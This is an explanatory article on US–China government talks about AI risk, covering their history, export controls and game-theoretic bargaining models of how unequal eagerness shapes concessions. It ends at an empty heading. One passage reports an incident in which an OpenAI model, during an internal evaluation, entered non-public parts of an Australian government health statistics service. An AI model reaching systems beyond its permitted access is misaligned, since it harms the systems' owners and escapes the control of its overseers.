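# Unequal eagerness for US–China AI risk talks and the bargaining leverage it creates

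## What are the US–China AI risk talks, and what does each side want from them?

The US–China AI risk talks are official meetings between the two governments about the risks that people will misuse advanced artificial intelligence (AI), that it will cause accidents, and that humans will lose control of it. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. There was no round in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the White House, and the talks resumed in September 2026. Officials and analysts in both countries disagree about which government wants the talks more, and the answer has probably changed over time. A government that cares less about a meeting may be able to ask for something in return for attending, or threaten to stay away.

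The talks themselves are fairly modest. According to the White House, the American delegation in Geneva came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Each delegation described how its government manages AI risk, and the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China.

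### What a dialogue can produce

Such talks probably need a shared vocabulary first. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two months later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what the recipient of an alert should do next.

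A recent accident illustrates why the definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been exposed. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's servers instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether it was a mistake or an American attack. A phone call would have helped only if both governments had already agreed that this kind of incident called for one. Christopher LaRoche made much the same argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes.

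Officials can also compare methods for testing AI models before companies release them. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder even that. The two presidents can issue a joint statement of principle, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in Lima in 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

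The talks are a dialogue, not a treaty. A treaty binds its parties under international law, and the US president can ratify one only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Arms control treaties often also include inspections so that each party can check on the other. A dialogue requires none of this. Either government can skip the next round without breaking any rule, so attendance itself can become something to bargain over.

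### The meetings so far

The main dates up to the end of November 2026 are these:

- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi agree that government experts should discuss AI risk.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: the two governments hold their first AI dialogue.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi make their statement on nuclear weapons.
- 2025: no official AI dialogue takes place.
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to launch a government dialogue on AI.
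- 20 September 2026, New York: senior economic officials discuss AI during trade talks.
- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: during Xi's state visit, the governments establish the dialogue and agree on an incident channel.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi discuss keeping AI under human control.

Chinese accounts, such as one from Fudan University in Shanghai, place the 2023 meeting in San Francisco; Woodside is a small town south of the city. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Trump and Xi expected to meet a fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in December. The governments had also promised a further exchange on AI in November, but as of 17 November they had not announced a separate date for it.

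### One channel, two names

The White House calls the arrangement of September 2026 the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They are the same thing. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements one after the other, and apart from the name they match almost word for word. (The Americans promised the next exchange "by" November, the Chinese "in" November.)

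Trump proposed the label "super intelligence" after complaining on social media about the word "AI". The label is a little confusing because the administration uses it to mean AI in general, while researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Berkowitz reported the White House's announcement that both governments had agreed to use the new term. However, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still used "AI" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

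Small differences like this are common because each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, which diplomats call a readout. A more important difference emerged after the Shenzhen meeting. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only Xi's broader wish that AI should always remain under human control, with no line about the military. The presidents may well have agreed on what Bessent described, but wording that appears in both governments' accounts is better evidence of what Beijing has accepted.

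### What Washington and Beijing want

Bessent gave the fullest public account of American aims in a speech on 10 November 2026, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and keep the two governments from misunderstanding each other. He expected officials to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and the incident channel would let either government warn the other quickly.

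Some American aims are less cooperative. Former US officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that safety talks offer Washington insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities. Washington also has a grievance about intellectual property, which Asia Times expected to be near the top of the September agenda. According to Fudan University, the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

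In September Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails (agreed limits or channels that keep competition from ending in disaster) because they might make the United States lose its lead. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters that month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

Beijing's stated aims are broader and vaguer. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks. China's public summary of the September arrangement listed none of the specific work areas that Bessent later set out, such as checks on models before release. In the Shenzhen readout, the sentence on AI appears alongside others in which Xi asked for more communication on trade and told the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing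 claims.

Claims about what else China might want are partly American guesswork. Before the Beijing summit in May, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, expected China to seek better access to US markets, lower tariffs, and looser sanctions and export controls, and perhaps to press for a change in the American position on Taiwan. That forecast covered the whole visit and is not evidence that Beijing has asked for any of these things in exchange for discussing AI. Asia Times reported that, in the view of Chinese commentators, the Trump administration sought the September talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI.

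### Export controls

The concession people most often say the US might have to make is to loosen its export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department introduced the main set in October 2022 and has revised it several times since. The rationale is that companies need very large numbers of these chips to train and run the strongest models, and the best designs come from American firms, above all Nvidia. Sellers need a licence for controlled chips, which the government can refuse. As of November 2026, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200. Bessent described it as second-tier and said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended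 them to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power without importing hardware. Fudan's account from earlier in the year describes continuing pressure inside the United States for tighter rules, including a bill that a House committee had advanced.

### Linking and separating

Negotiators can choose whether to tie chips to the safety talks. Issue linkage means making progress on one issue depend on what happens on another. For example, Beijing might offer to share its testing methods only after Washington dropped a chip rule. The dropped rule would be a side payment, which is a concession on one issue in return for agreement on another. In a larger version of this trade, sometimes called "chips for safety", Washington would loosen export controls and Beijing would make commitments on AI safety.

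Under the opposite policy, compartmentalization, governments keep talks on one issue going whatever happens on others. Bessent took this position when asked about military AI after Shenzhen, saying that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding on human involvement.

The way the two governments have organised the talks makes it harder to separate AI risk from trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the New York meeting, which was a round of trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives that meeting's discussion of AI a single sentence at the end. When the same people handle tariffs and AI warnings in the same meeting, they can easily trade one for the other. Something similar may have happened in Geneva. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that the Americans sent technical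 experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion veered into politics and trade. This may slightly overstate the contrast, since the White House's list of the Chinese delegation includes the science and industry ministries.

Governments can also use unofficial meetings. In Track 2 talks, experts from both countries meet without any official standing. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such talks on AI since 2019. Track 1.5 talks add officials who attend in a private capacity. Participants can suggest ideas that neither government is ready to endorse, but they cannot commit their governments to anything or act as an official contact in an emergency, such as an AI model breaking into a computer system.

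### Why would a meeting have a price?

Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but they pointed out that an extinction event would devastate both China and the United States, and that terrorists using AI could endanger both. A channel for communicating about AI incidents would benefit both countries and take only a few days of officials' time, so one would expect each government to take part out of self-interest, without asking for anything in return.

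Yet Brookings says that to set the talks on the right path, the two governments need to address how the dialogue relates to chip export controls, among other questions. Rivalry is part of the explanation. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Companies face the same pressure. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned in the same announcement that Chinese firms might eventually pull ahead. Such competition can explain why neither government wants to slow down first, but not why one should have to make concessions to get the other to talk, or which one would end up making them.

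## Why does wanting talks more weaken a negotiator?

When talks are about to fail, the government that would lose more has more reason to give way. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that if two countries depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one can often gain influence because it would lose less from a break. They called this imbalance asymmetrical interdependence and described it as potential power, which a government still has to turn into results by bargaining.

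They also distinguished the immediate harm of a break from the harm that remains after a government has adjusted. Two countries might import the same share of their oil and suffer equally on the day the supply stops. But if one of them can switch to domestic oil at moderate cost, the other will be in a much weaker position a year later. For AI talks, this means how alarmed a government is on the day a round fails matters less than what it still can't replace months later.

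Keohane and Nye did not try to calculate the size of the advantage. Economists' bargaining models allow this, though only under strong assumptions.

### A worked example

Suppose governments A and B (neither stands for a particular country) are considering a regular dialogue on AI risk. The dialogue is worth 10 to A and 2 to B, in a unit both value, such as billions of dollars of tariff relief. Each government's walk-away value, which is what it gets if there are no talks or no deal, is 0.

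The two governments would gain 12 in total from the talks. If they split this equally, each ends up with 6. A gets 10 from the talks themselves and B gets 2, so A has to give B a side payment of 4. B receives this payment even though the talks would have benefited it without one.

Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gives a simple intuition for why bargainers would agree to an equal division. Whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, and so has less incentive to be tough. Before any payment, A has 10 to lose and B has only 2, so B is more willing to put the talks at risk by making a demand. At a payment of 4, each has 6 to lose. If B demanded 7, it would have 9 to lose and A only 3, so B would now have more reason to fear a breakdown.

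In general, the payment is half the difference between what the two governments gain from a deal compared with walking away, so it falls if A gains less or B gains more. If A has a substitute for the talks worth 4, its gain from a deal is 6 instead of 10, and the payment drops to 2. This result depends on A being able to keep using the substitute while the two governments argue. If instead B comes to value the talks at 8 and A is just as eager as before, the total is 18, each gets 9, and A pays only 1. If both governments valued the talks at 10, neither would pay anything, however desperate they both were.

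### Where the equal split comes from

It may seem that the equal split just assumes that governments are fair. But Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived it from more basic conditions. The mathematician imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences completely. He then set three conditions for the agreement they would reach:

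- No other available agreement would be better for both of them.
- If they would choose an agreement from a large set of options, they would also choose it from a smaller set that still contains it.
- If their positions are exactly alike, they gain equally.

Nash proved that the only agreement that meets all three conditions is the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains, each measured against the outcome without cooperation. In the example, if A pays *p*, the product is (10 − *p*) × (2 + *p*). It is 20 with no payment, 35 with a payment of 3 or 5, and at its maximum of 36 with a payment of 4.

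In his proof, Nash chose each person's units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each of them a gain of exactly 1. If another available agreement had gains adding up to more than 2, a lottery between it and the first could give a product above 1, which is the maximum. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a square that treats the two people alike. If every point in the square were available, the first and third conditions would require a gain of 1 each. By the second condition, that must also be the choice from the original, smaller set.

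Nash assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which limits how far this applies to rival states. Two governments that can tighten export rules or cut off supplies while they negotiate can each lower the other's walk-away value.

### What "wanting more" has to mean

Wanting a deal more, in the everyday sense of feeling more strongly about it, has no effect on the result in Nash's bargaining theory. His example has two people, Bill and Jack, who barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. On the scales Nash made up for them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If we multiply all of Jack's numbers by ten, as though he felt ten times as strongly about everything, the same seven objects change hands. Each scale is arbitrary, so Bill's 12 can't be meaningfully compared with Jack's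 5.

The 10 and the 2 in the example therefore have to be amounts of something that A and B could exchange. Nash also covered this case. When two people can pay each other money and value it at a roughly constant rate, each makes the same money profit. The values in the example measure how much of something else each government would give up to have the talks. If A's ministers worry deeply about AI accidents but would not cut a single tariff to get an incident channel, A is not the more eager side in this sense. A government that rarely mentions AI safety but would loosen an important export rule to keep the dialogue going is very eager.

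To get each other to attend meetings, governments usually offer policy concessions rather than cash, and a concession may be worth more or less to the receiver than to the giver. If every unit A gives up is worth two to B, then under Nash's rule A gives up 4.5 and keeps 5.5, while B ends up with 11. If every unit A gives up is worth only half a unit to B, A gives up 3 and keeps 7. B does best by asking for something it values highly and A would hardly miss.

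It is unclear how much Washington could gain in talks by easing its chip controls. If Nvidia's H200 is second-tier, as Bessent says, Washington would give up fairly little by offering it, but Chinese companies have ordered few, so Beijing would probably not concede much in return. A licence for the most advanced chips would presumably be worth far more to China, but Washington would also give up more by granting it.

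### Paying on another issue

Now suppose that A has no concession to offer B. B must choose between a meeting worth 2 to it and no meeting, worth 0, so it attends. B could threaten to stay away, but if it did so it would lose 2 and get no concession in return. In this case, A's greater eagerness does not hurt A.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains how cooperation can depend on whether people have a way to compensate each other. It describes two neighbours who would each give 8 hours a week to have a scout troop. Running one takes 10 hours, and one person has to do the whole job. The troop is worth 16 hours to the two of them together, but it may never start unless one neighbour can compensate the other with something else, such as gardening. In diplomacy, one of the main ways to compensate the other side is to concede on another issue.

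This is why the agenda matters so much. In another of Schelling's cases, two countries negotiate over tariffs on cheese and cars. One could seek a better result by threatening to raise an unrelated tariff. But if the other country's negotiators are authorized to discuss only cheese and cars, the first country has to save the threat for another occasion. The US–China meeting in New York in September 2026, which covered both trade and AI, left more room for threats and payments of this kind.

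Linking issues can sometimes help the keener party instead. Schelling also considered two projects that each cost 3 and are worth 4 to the keener party and 2 to the other. If they discuss the projects separately, the keener party pays for both, because the other would never do either one alone. If the keener party can link them, it can offer to do one project and threaten to abandon both unless the other party does the second. The other party accepts, because it gets benefits of 4 for a cost of 3, and the keener party's costs fall by half. But the keener party would rather do both projects alone than lose them, so it has to make its threat believable.

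### How much of the range is up for grabs

Schelling was less confident than Nash that logic alone could determine a price. In the 10-and-2 example, A gains from the talks if it pays B anything less than 10, and B gains even if it pays A nearly 2. Any agreement between those limits is better for both than no talks, and both know it. Schelling wrote that "there is no resting place" in such a bargain. Whatever the two are about to settle on, at least one would have accepted less, so the other can always press for more.

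According to Schelling, one party often settles a bargain by binding itself to a position. His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. If the seller knows about the bet and can't get it cancelled, the seller can do no better than accept $16,000. In the same way, if A could bind itself to pay nothing for the talks, B would do better to attend than to stay home. If B bound itself first to a demand of 9, A would do better to pay. If both bound themselves to these positions at the same time, they would lose a dialogue that both wanted.

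Schelling applied this to the United States in 1956. He argued that a president who is free to make the best deal available may end up conceding controversial points because other governments know, or "believe obstinately," that Washington would rather concede than end the negotiations. A president can hold firm more easily when Congress has fixed the US position by law and there is no time to change it. If Congress wrote today's chip rules into a statute, for example, American negotiators would have less to give away and a better excuse for refusing.

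Schelling even objected to the usual meaning of "bargaining power", writing that the ability to withstand losses is not always an advantage, and neither are wealth or intelligence. His view conflicts with the simple story about eagerness. He held that A's greater need for the talks determines how much A could lose in the bargaining, but how much it does lose depends on which side can first make a commitment that the other believes. The equal split of 6 and 6 is therefore best read as a benchmark.

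### Impatience

The example so far leaves out time. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining in which delay reduces a deal's value. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain. If one refuses a proposal, it makes the next one, but by then the gain is worth less to both. The number *d*A is the fraction of a deal's value that A would still get if the deal came one round later, and *d*B is the same for B. A value of 0.8 means that a round of delay destroys a fifth of the deal's value, and 0.95 means that it destroys a twentieth.

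When A makes a proposal, it has to offer B only as much as B could get by refusing and making its own proposal next time, reduced by the cost of waiting. B reasons in the same way about A. Call A's share *x* when A proposes, and B's share *y* when B proposes. Then 1 − *x* = *d*B·*y*, and 1 − *y* = *d*A·*x*. Solving these two equations gives the share of whichever party proposes first, here A:

*x* = (1 − *d*B) / (1 − *d*A·*d*B)

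If both parties have a *d* of 0.95, A gets about 51% of the total gain, with the extra 1% coming from going first. If A's *d* is 0.8 and B's is still 0.95, A gets about 21%. In the earlier example, where the total gain was 12, this would leave A with only 2.5. Its side payment would rise from roughly 4 to 7.5, although A values the talks no more than before.

In this model, the two parties reach agreement in the first round, so A never has to wait. A still accepts a worse deal because both parties can work out how much waiting would hurt it.

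A government that thinks the danger from AI is growing fast is in a weaker bargaining position if it expects much of the harm to come before the next meeting. Suppose a round of bargaining takes six months and an incident channel would prevent harm worth 10 to A over the channel's lifetime. If A expects 2 of that harm in the next six months, a delay loses a fifth of the channel's value, so A's *d* is 0.8. If A expects only 0.5 in the next six months because the worst is several years off, its *d* is 0.95, even if the eventual danger is enormous.

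The split also depends on whether the other government shares this belief. If both think that a fifth of the harm is that close, both have a *d* of 0.8, and the first proposer gets about 56%. If only one government expects an accident soon, it will concede more, even if an accident would hurt both countries equally. The more alarmed government therefore has a bargaining reason, as well as a safety reason, to persuade its rival that the danger is near.

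### Why states hold out

In Rubinstein's model, the parties can divide the gain in any proportion. Diplomats often have fewer options, and each government holds out for the version of the agreement it prefers. The political scientist Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treated this as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one party gives up. Both states would rather have either of two possible deals than none, but they disagree about which is better, and each loses something for every day without cooperation. Fearon calls the state that loses less from the delay the more powerful one on that issue.

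In one version of Fearon's model, each state knows how much it loses by having no agreement, but not how much the other loses. This loss ranges from 1 to 2, on a scale where getting the better deal instead of the worse one is worth 1. If the states discount the future at 10% a year, a state with the highest possible loss gives up immediately. With a loss of 1.5 it would hold out for about four years, and with a loss of 1.2 for about eleven. These durations depend on figures Fearon chose for simplicity. The important result is that the state that suffers less from having no agreement waits longer and gets its preferred terms.

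When both states know exactly how much each loses by waiting, though, the same model also has solutions in which greater losses for one state make its opponent give up sooner. In these solutions, each state chooses at random when to quit. A state is willing to wait only if the chance that its opponent will quit makes up for what it loses by waiting, so a state that loses more needs an opponent who is quicker to quit. It's hard to believe that foreign ministries behave like this, but these solutions do mean that eagerness doesn't weaken a negotiator in all bargaining, and that its effect depends partly on what each government knows about the other.

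Some scholars had argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future and expect to keep dealing with each other. Fearon agreed that this makes agreements easier to enforce, but argued that it also makes states bargain harder over the terms, since they will have to live with them for longer. In the version of his model with unknown costs, lowering the discount rate from 20% to 10% lengthens the average wait before one state gives up from about a year and a half to about three years. By this reasoning, Washington and Beijing should find it harder to settle the rules of a permanent incident channel than to agree on a single joint statement, like the one on nuclear weapons in 2024.

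There is an exception when states expect any agreement to collapse, because they then have no reason to hold out for a better one. Fearon expected such states to discuss how to monitor each other, sign something vague, or not bargain at all. The September 2026 arrangement, in which the governments agreed on an incident channel without publicly defining an incident, fits the description of a vague agreement fairly well. If so, the right to attend such a dialogue should not be worth a large concession. A government that granted a chip licence in return would be giving the buyer hardware it can keep, in exchange for a promise that its rival could drop at any time.

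Fearon's historical examples suggest that negotiators think about who needs a deal more. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks in the 1960s, the other governments believed that the United States could not let the talks fail. John W. Evans, whose history Fearon quotes, inferred that this belief encouraged them to wait for further American concessions. Their hopes of getting more faded in May 1967, when the president's negotiating authority from Congress was about to expire and the administration did not ask for more time. The crucial concessions came just before the deadline. This evidence is only suggestive, because Evans was inferring what the negotiators believed.

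In the Cold War arms race, American officials thought they were the side that could wait. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and concluded that Washington should not give up this advantage for little in return. He knew the arms race was expensive for the United States too, but he expected Moscow to give in first.

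### Do people bargain this way in experiments?

In the example, a substitute worth 4 would cut A's payment from 4 to 2. Economists have tested this kind of claim in the laboratory and found that it holds only for some substitutes.

Suppose that A can get its substitute only by abandoning the talks for good, perhaps because the substitute is a pact with other countries that excludes B. A would get 6 from its deal with B, so B has no reason to believe a threat to leave for something worth 4, and the payment stays at 4. But A would leave for something worth 7, so B would have to let A keep at least 7, which means accepting a payment of 3. Putting 7 into Nash's formula as A's walk-away value, as economists often used to do, would instead lower the payment to 0.5.

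*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared these two ways of predicting a deal by having people bargain. One uses Nash's solution and treats the outside option as what a bargainer gets if there is no agreement. The other follows Rubinstein in analysing the bargaining step by step, and implies that an outside option matters only if a bargainer would actually leave to take it. The step-by-step prediction performed well by comparison.

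For governments, it therefore matters when a substitute is available. Unofficial meetings between experts can continue while official talks are stalled. They make waiting less harmful, so they should reduce what a government has to concede, as the original example suggests. An alternative available only after a final break gives a government little leverage unless it is better than the deal on offer.

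In a later study, *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) tested combinations of four factors: how much value the players lost through delay, whether they had an outside option, how likely the bargaining was to end without a deal, and who moved first. The results largely contradicted the game-theoretic predictions, and the players often wasted some of the available gain. Players without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and those with one seemed to expect this. Even so, the players' behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a larger difference. The theory therefore seems better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

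Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) studied what happens when one person has a much better walk-away value. Participants earned these values rather than being assigned them. About a quarter of the time, one person could get more than half of the total by refusing to agree, so an equal split would have been irrational for that person. The participants bargained under two sets of rules, one of them fairly free in form. Under Nash's solution, each extra unit of walk-away value should bring a bargainer half a unit more, but participants responded less than that to their bargaining positions. Anbarci and Feltovich call people's failure to make full use of a strong position a recurring puzzle in such experiments.

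If governments behave similarly, B would get less than 4 in the example, but they may not. People in these experiments divide a known sum of money and do not have to defend the result to a legislature or party leadership. Officials have months to prepare and can consult specialists whose job is to find the other government's weak points, so they may exploit an advantage more thoroughly than a volunteer in a laboratory would.

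However, governments can't see each other's gains. When people in an experiment divide a known sum of money, the habit of splitting evenly pulls them towards half each. Two governments discussing AI have no such sum to divide. The visibly equal terms are that both send a delegation, both report incidents, and neither pays the other. A norm of equal treatment might then pull the side payment towards zero, even when one government clearly gets more out of the talks.

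## When can the less eager side hold talks hostage, and how does perceived eagerness set the price?

Holding talks hostage means suspending them, or threatening to, in order to win a concession on another issue. A government may do this even if the talks began on equal terms. In the earlier example, the talks are worth 10 to A and 2 to B. Suppose they are already running and A made no concession to start them. B then threatens to stop attending unless A makes a concession, such as dropping an export rule, that would leave A worse off by 6 and B better off by 5.

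If A gives in, it keeps 4 of its 10 and B ends up with 7. If A refuses and B leaves, both get nothing. A prefers 4 to nothing, so it gives in if it believes B's threat to leave. But B would also lose something by leaving, so A has a reason to doubt the threat.

### Trade and extortion

Linking two issues is often harmless. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-known proposals for linkage seemed to come from countries trying to extend their bargaining power on one issue to others. Drawing on the economic theory of exchange, they described another motive, which is that linkage can help governments complete more agreements that benefit both. Suppose an incident channel would make government A better off by 5 and government B worse off by 1, while a tariff cut would make B better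 off by 4 and A worse off by 2. Neither agreement can pass alone, because one government would lose from it. If they link the two, each gains 3.

*The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) distinguishes this kind of mutual linkage from linkage that rests on coercion or threats, using simple games in which two states each choose between two actions. Mutual linkage lets states escape an outcome that is worse for all of them than some alternative. B's demand is linkage by threat, which is close to what earlier writers called blackmail. The demand leaves A with 4 instead of 10 and shrinks the total from 12 to 11, because A loses more from the concession than B gains.

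Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, pointed out that adding an issue can also wreck a deal that was available without it. If B insists on a concession that would leave A worse off by 11, A does better without the talks, and both governments lose a dialogue they wanted.

Whether a demand counts as extortion depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the talks have not started, and B offers to join if A makes the same concession, which lowers A's payoff by 6 and raises B's by 5. A gains 4 and B gains 7 compared with having no talks, so this looks like ordinary trade. If the talks are already running, the same concession leaves A worse off than if B had made no demand.

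*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the distinction more exact. A demand is extortion only if the victim's surrender is the best outcome for the extorter and leaves the victim worse off than if there had been no threat. Carrying out the threat must also leave the extorter worse off than either backing down or never having threatened would. B's threat meets these conditions as long as B benefits from the talks. But if the talks left B worse off by 1, perhaps because its experts might give away secrets, B would leave anyway, and A's concession would be compensation for staying.

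A can't easily tell which situation it is in, because B would say the same things in both. Even if B finds the talks useful, it has an incentive to describe them as a burden.

Oye (1992) wrote in *Economic Discrimination and Political Exchange* that nations may "extort, exchange, or explain". He expected them to rely far more on exchange and explanation than on extortion, and looked for this pattern in the economic diplomacy of the 1930s and 1980s. He admitted that these decades were not an independent test, because he had developed the theory and the case studies together. His work therefore gives some reason to expect extortion to be uncommon, but not conclusive evidence.

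### The odds B needs

B gets 2 without a threat. If it threatens to leave, it gets 7 when A gives in and nothing when A refuses and B leaves. If *p* is the chance that A gives in, B's average result from threatening is 7*p*. This is more than 2 when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%, so B can expect to gain from a threat even if A will probably refuse.

Now suppose B values the talks at 8. It would get 13 if A gave in, but it would risk losing the 8, so it needs *p* to be above 8/13, or about 62%. In general, the break-even chance is the value of the talks to B divided by the sum of that value and the value of the concession. The less a government values the talks, the lower the chance of success it needs to justify putting them at risk.

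If A refuses, it keeps the full 10 if B backs down and gets nothing if B leaves. If A gives in, it gets 4 for certain. A should therefore give in if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to leave. If the talks were worth 20 to A, that threshold would fall to 30%, so an eager government may yield to a threat it thinks is probably a bluff. If A valued the talks at less than 6, it should refuse even if it were sure that B would leave.

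Threats have a poor record in general. Cebul and co-authors cite Art and Cronin's review of 15 prominent cases of US coercive diplomacy, which found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes. American demands in such disputes have included that North Korea give up developing nuclear weapons, a far larger concession than changing an export rule, so the failure rate may not carry over to talks about AI. Even a similar failure rate might not deter a government from making threats if it needs them to work only three times in ten.

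A may also refuse because it expects B to make further demands. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, a threat works only if the target also believes that complying will spare it. Suppose A concedes 6 and B repeats the threat a few months later. A can't recover the first 6, so it has the same reason to concede as before. If it concedes again, it will have given up 12 for talks worth 10. If A expects this, it does better to refuse at the start. B therefore has to offer some assurance that one concession will be enough, which is difficult when it has just shown that it is willing to put the talks at risk over an unrelated issue.

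### If A refuses

Once A has said no, B would only lose the 2 it gains from the talks if it left, so it would do better to find an excuse and attend the next round. A can predict this and should ignore the threat, so B has no reason to make it. If the two governments faced this choice only once and understood each other perfectly, B could not hold the talks hostage.

Governments meet repeatedly, though, and a reputation for carrying out threats can be worth a short-term loss. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, showed this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and crash unless one swerves. In a single game, fear of a crash makes driving straight on less tempting. If the game repeats indefinitely, a driver may refuse to swerve today so that the other driver will swerve in future.

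B might give up talks worth 2 today for the same reason. Suppose it expects one later chance to demand a concession worth 5. Leaving now makes sense if doing so raises the chance of winning that concession by more than 40 percentage points. If the talks are worth 8 to B, no single concession of this size would make up for losing them. B may also be thinking of other governments that depend on talks with it and are watching how it responds when one of them refuses a demand.

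The word "hostage" is slightly misleading here. As Stein noted, kidnappers can't bring dead hostages back to life, and whether a threatened action can be undone affects how believable the threat is. A government can end a suspension at any time, so it risks little by starting one. That makes the threat fairly easy to believe, but it also limits what the government can win with it. If both sides expect a break to last for a quarter of the dialogue's life, B loses only 0.5 and A loses 2.5. B may well go through with that, but A won't give up 6 to avoid losing 2.5. To win the concession, B has to convince A that the break would last for at least 60% of the dialogue's life, in which case B would lose at least 1.2.

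A government can make such a threat work even if it is the more eager side. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) rejects the common argument that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the government making it. Even if the talks were worth 12 to B and 10 to A, A would still rather give up 6 than lose them, if it believed that B would leave. Slantchev lists three ways to make a threat convincing: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's own future payoffs, or manipulating the risk of disaster. For example, a leader could promise the public not to send anyone while a certain export rule stands, so that attending anyway would be humiliating. B has less need for such measures when it would lose only 2 by leaving.

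### When B is unsure how eager A is

The analysis so far assumes that B knows exactly how much A values the talks. Real governments have to guess, and their guesses affect what they ask for.

Suppose B knows only that the talks are worth either 10 or 4 to A. B makes one final demand for a concession that helps B as much as it hurts A, and the talks end if A refuses. B has two sensible options. It can ask for 4, which A will accept in either case, or for 10, which only an eager A will accept. Strictly, B would have to ask for slightly less than 4 so that a less eager A still gains something.

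If B asks for 4, it is certain to get 6, which is the 4 plus the 2 it gains from the talks themselves. If it asks for 10, it gets 12 when A is eager and nothing otherwise. Let *q* be the chance that A is eager. Asking for 10 is better when 12*q* is more than 6, which means *q* is above one half.

If B sees a 49% chance that A is eager, it asks for 4 and the talks go ahead. At 51%, it asks for 10, and there is a 49% chance that the talks collapse. B's average result rises only from 6 to 6.12, but an eager A loses the 6 it would have kept under the smaller demand. If A turns out to be lukewarm, B gets nothing instead of 6, and both governments lose a dialogue they could have continued on terms acceptable to both.

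B's own stake matters too. If the talks are worth 8 to B, the smaller demand gives it 12 for certain, and the larger demand of 10 gives it either 18 or nothing. B should then make the larger demand only if it is more than two thirds sure that A is eager.

The demand jumps from 4 to 10 because A has only two possible levels of eagerness in this example. With many levels, it would usually rise more gradually. B could also ask for 10 and come down if A refused. But an eager A that expected this would also refuse and wait for the lower demand, so B would learn less from a refusal and both governments would lose time. In more realistic versions, B still asks for more when it thinks A is more eager, and accepts a higher risk of breakdown in doing so.

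### How eagerness shows

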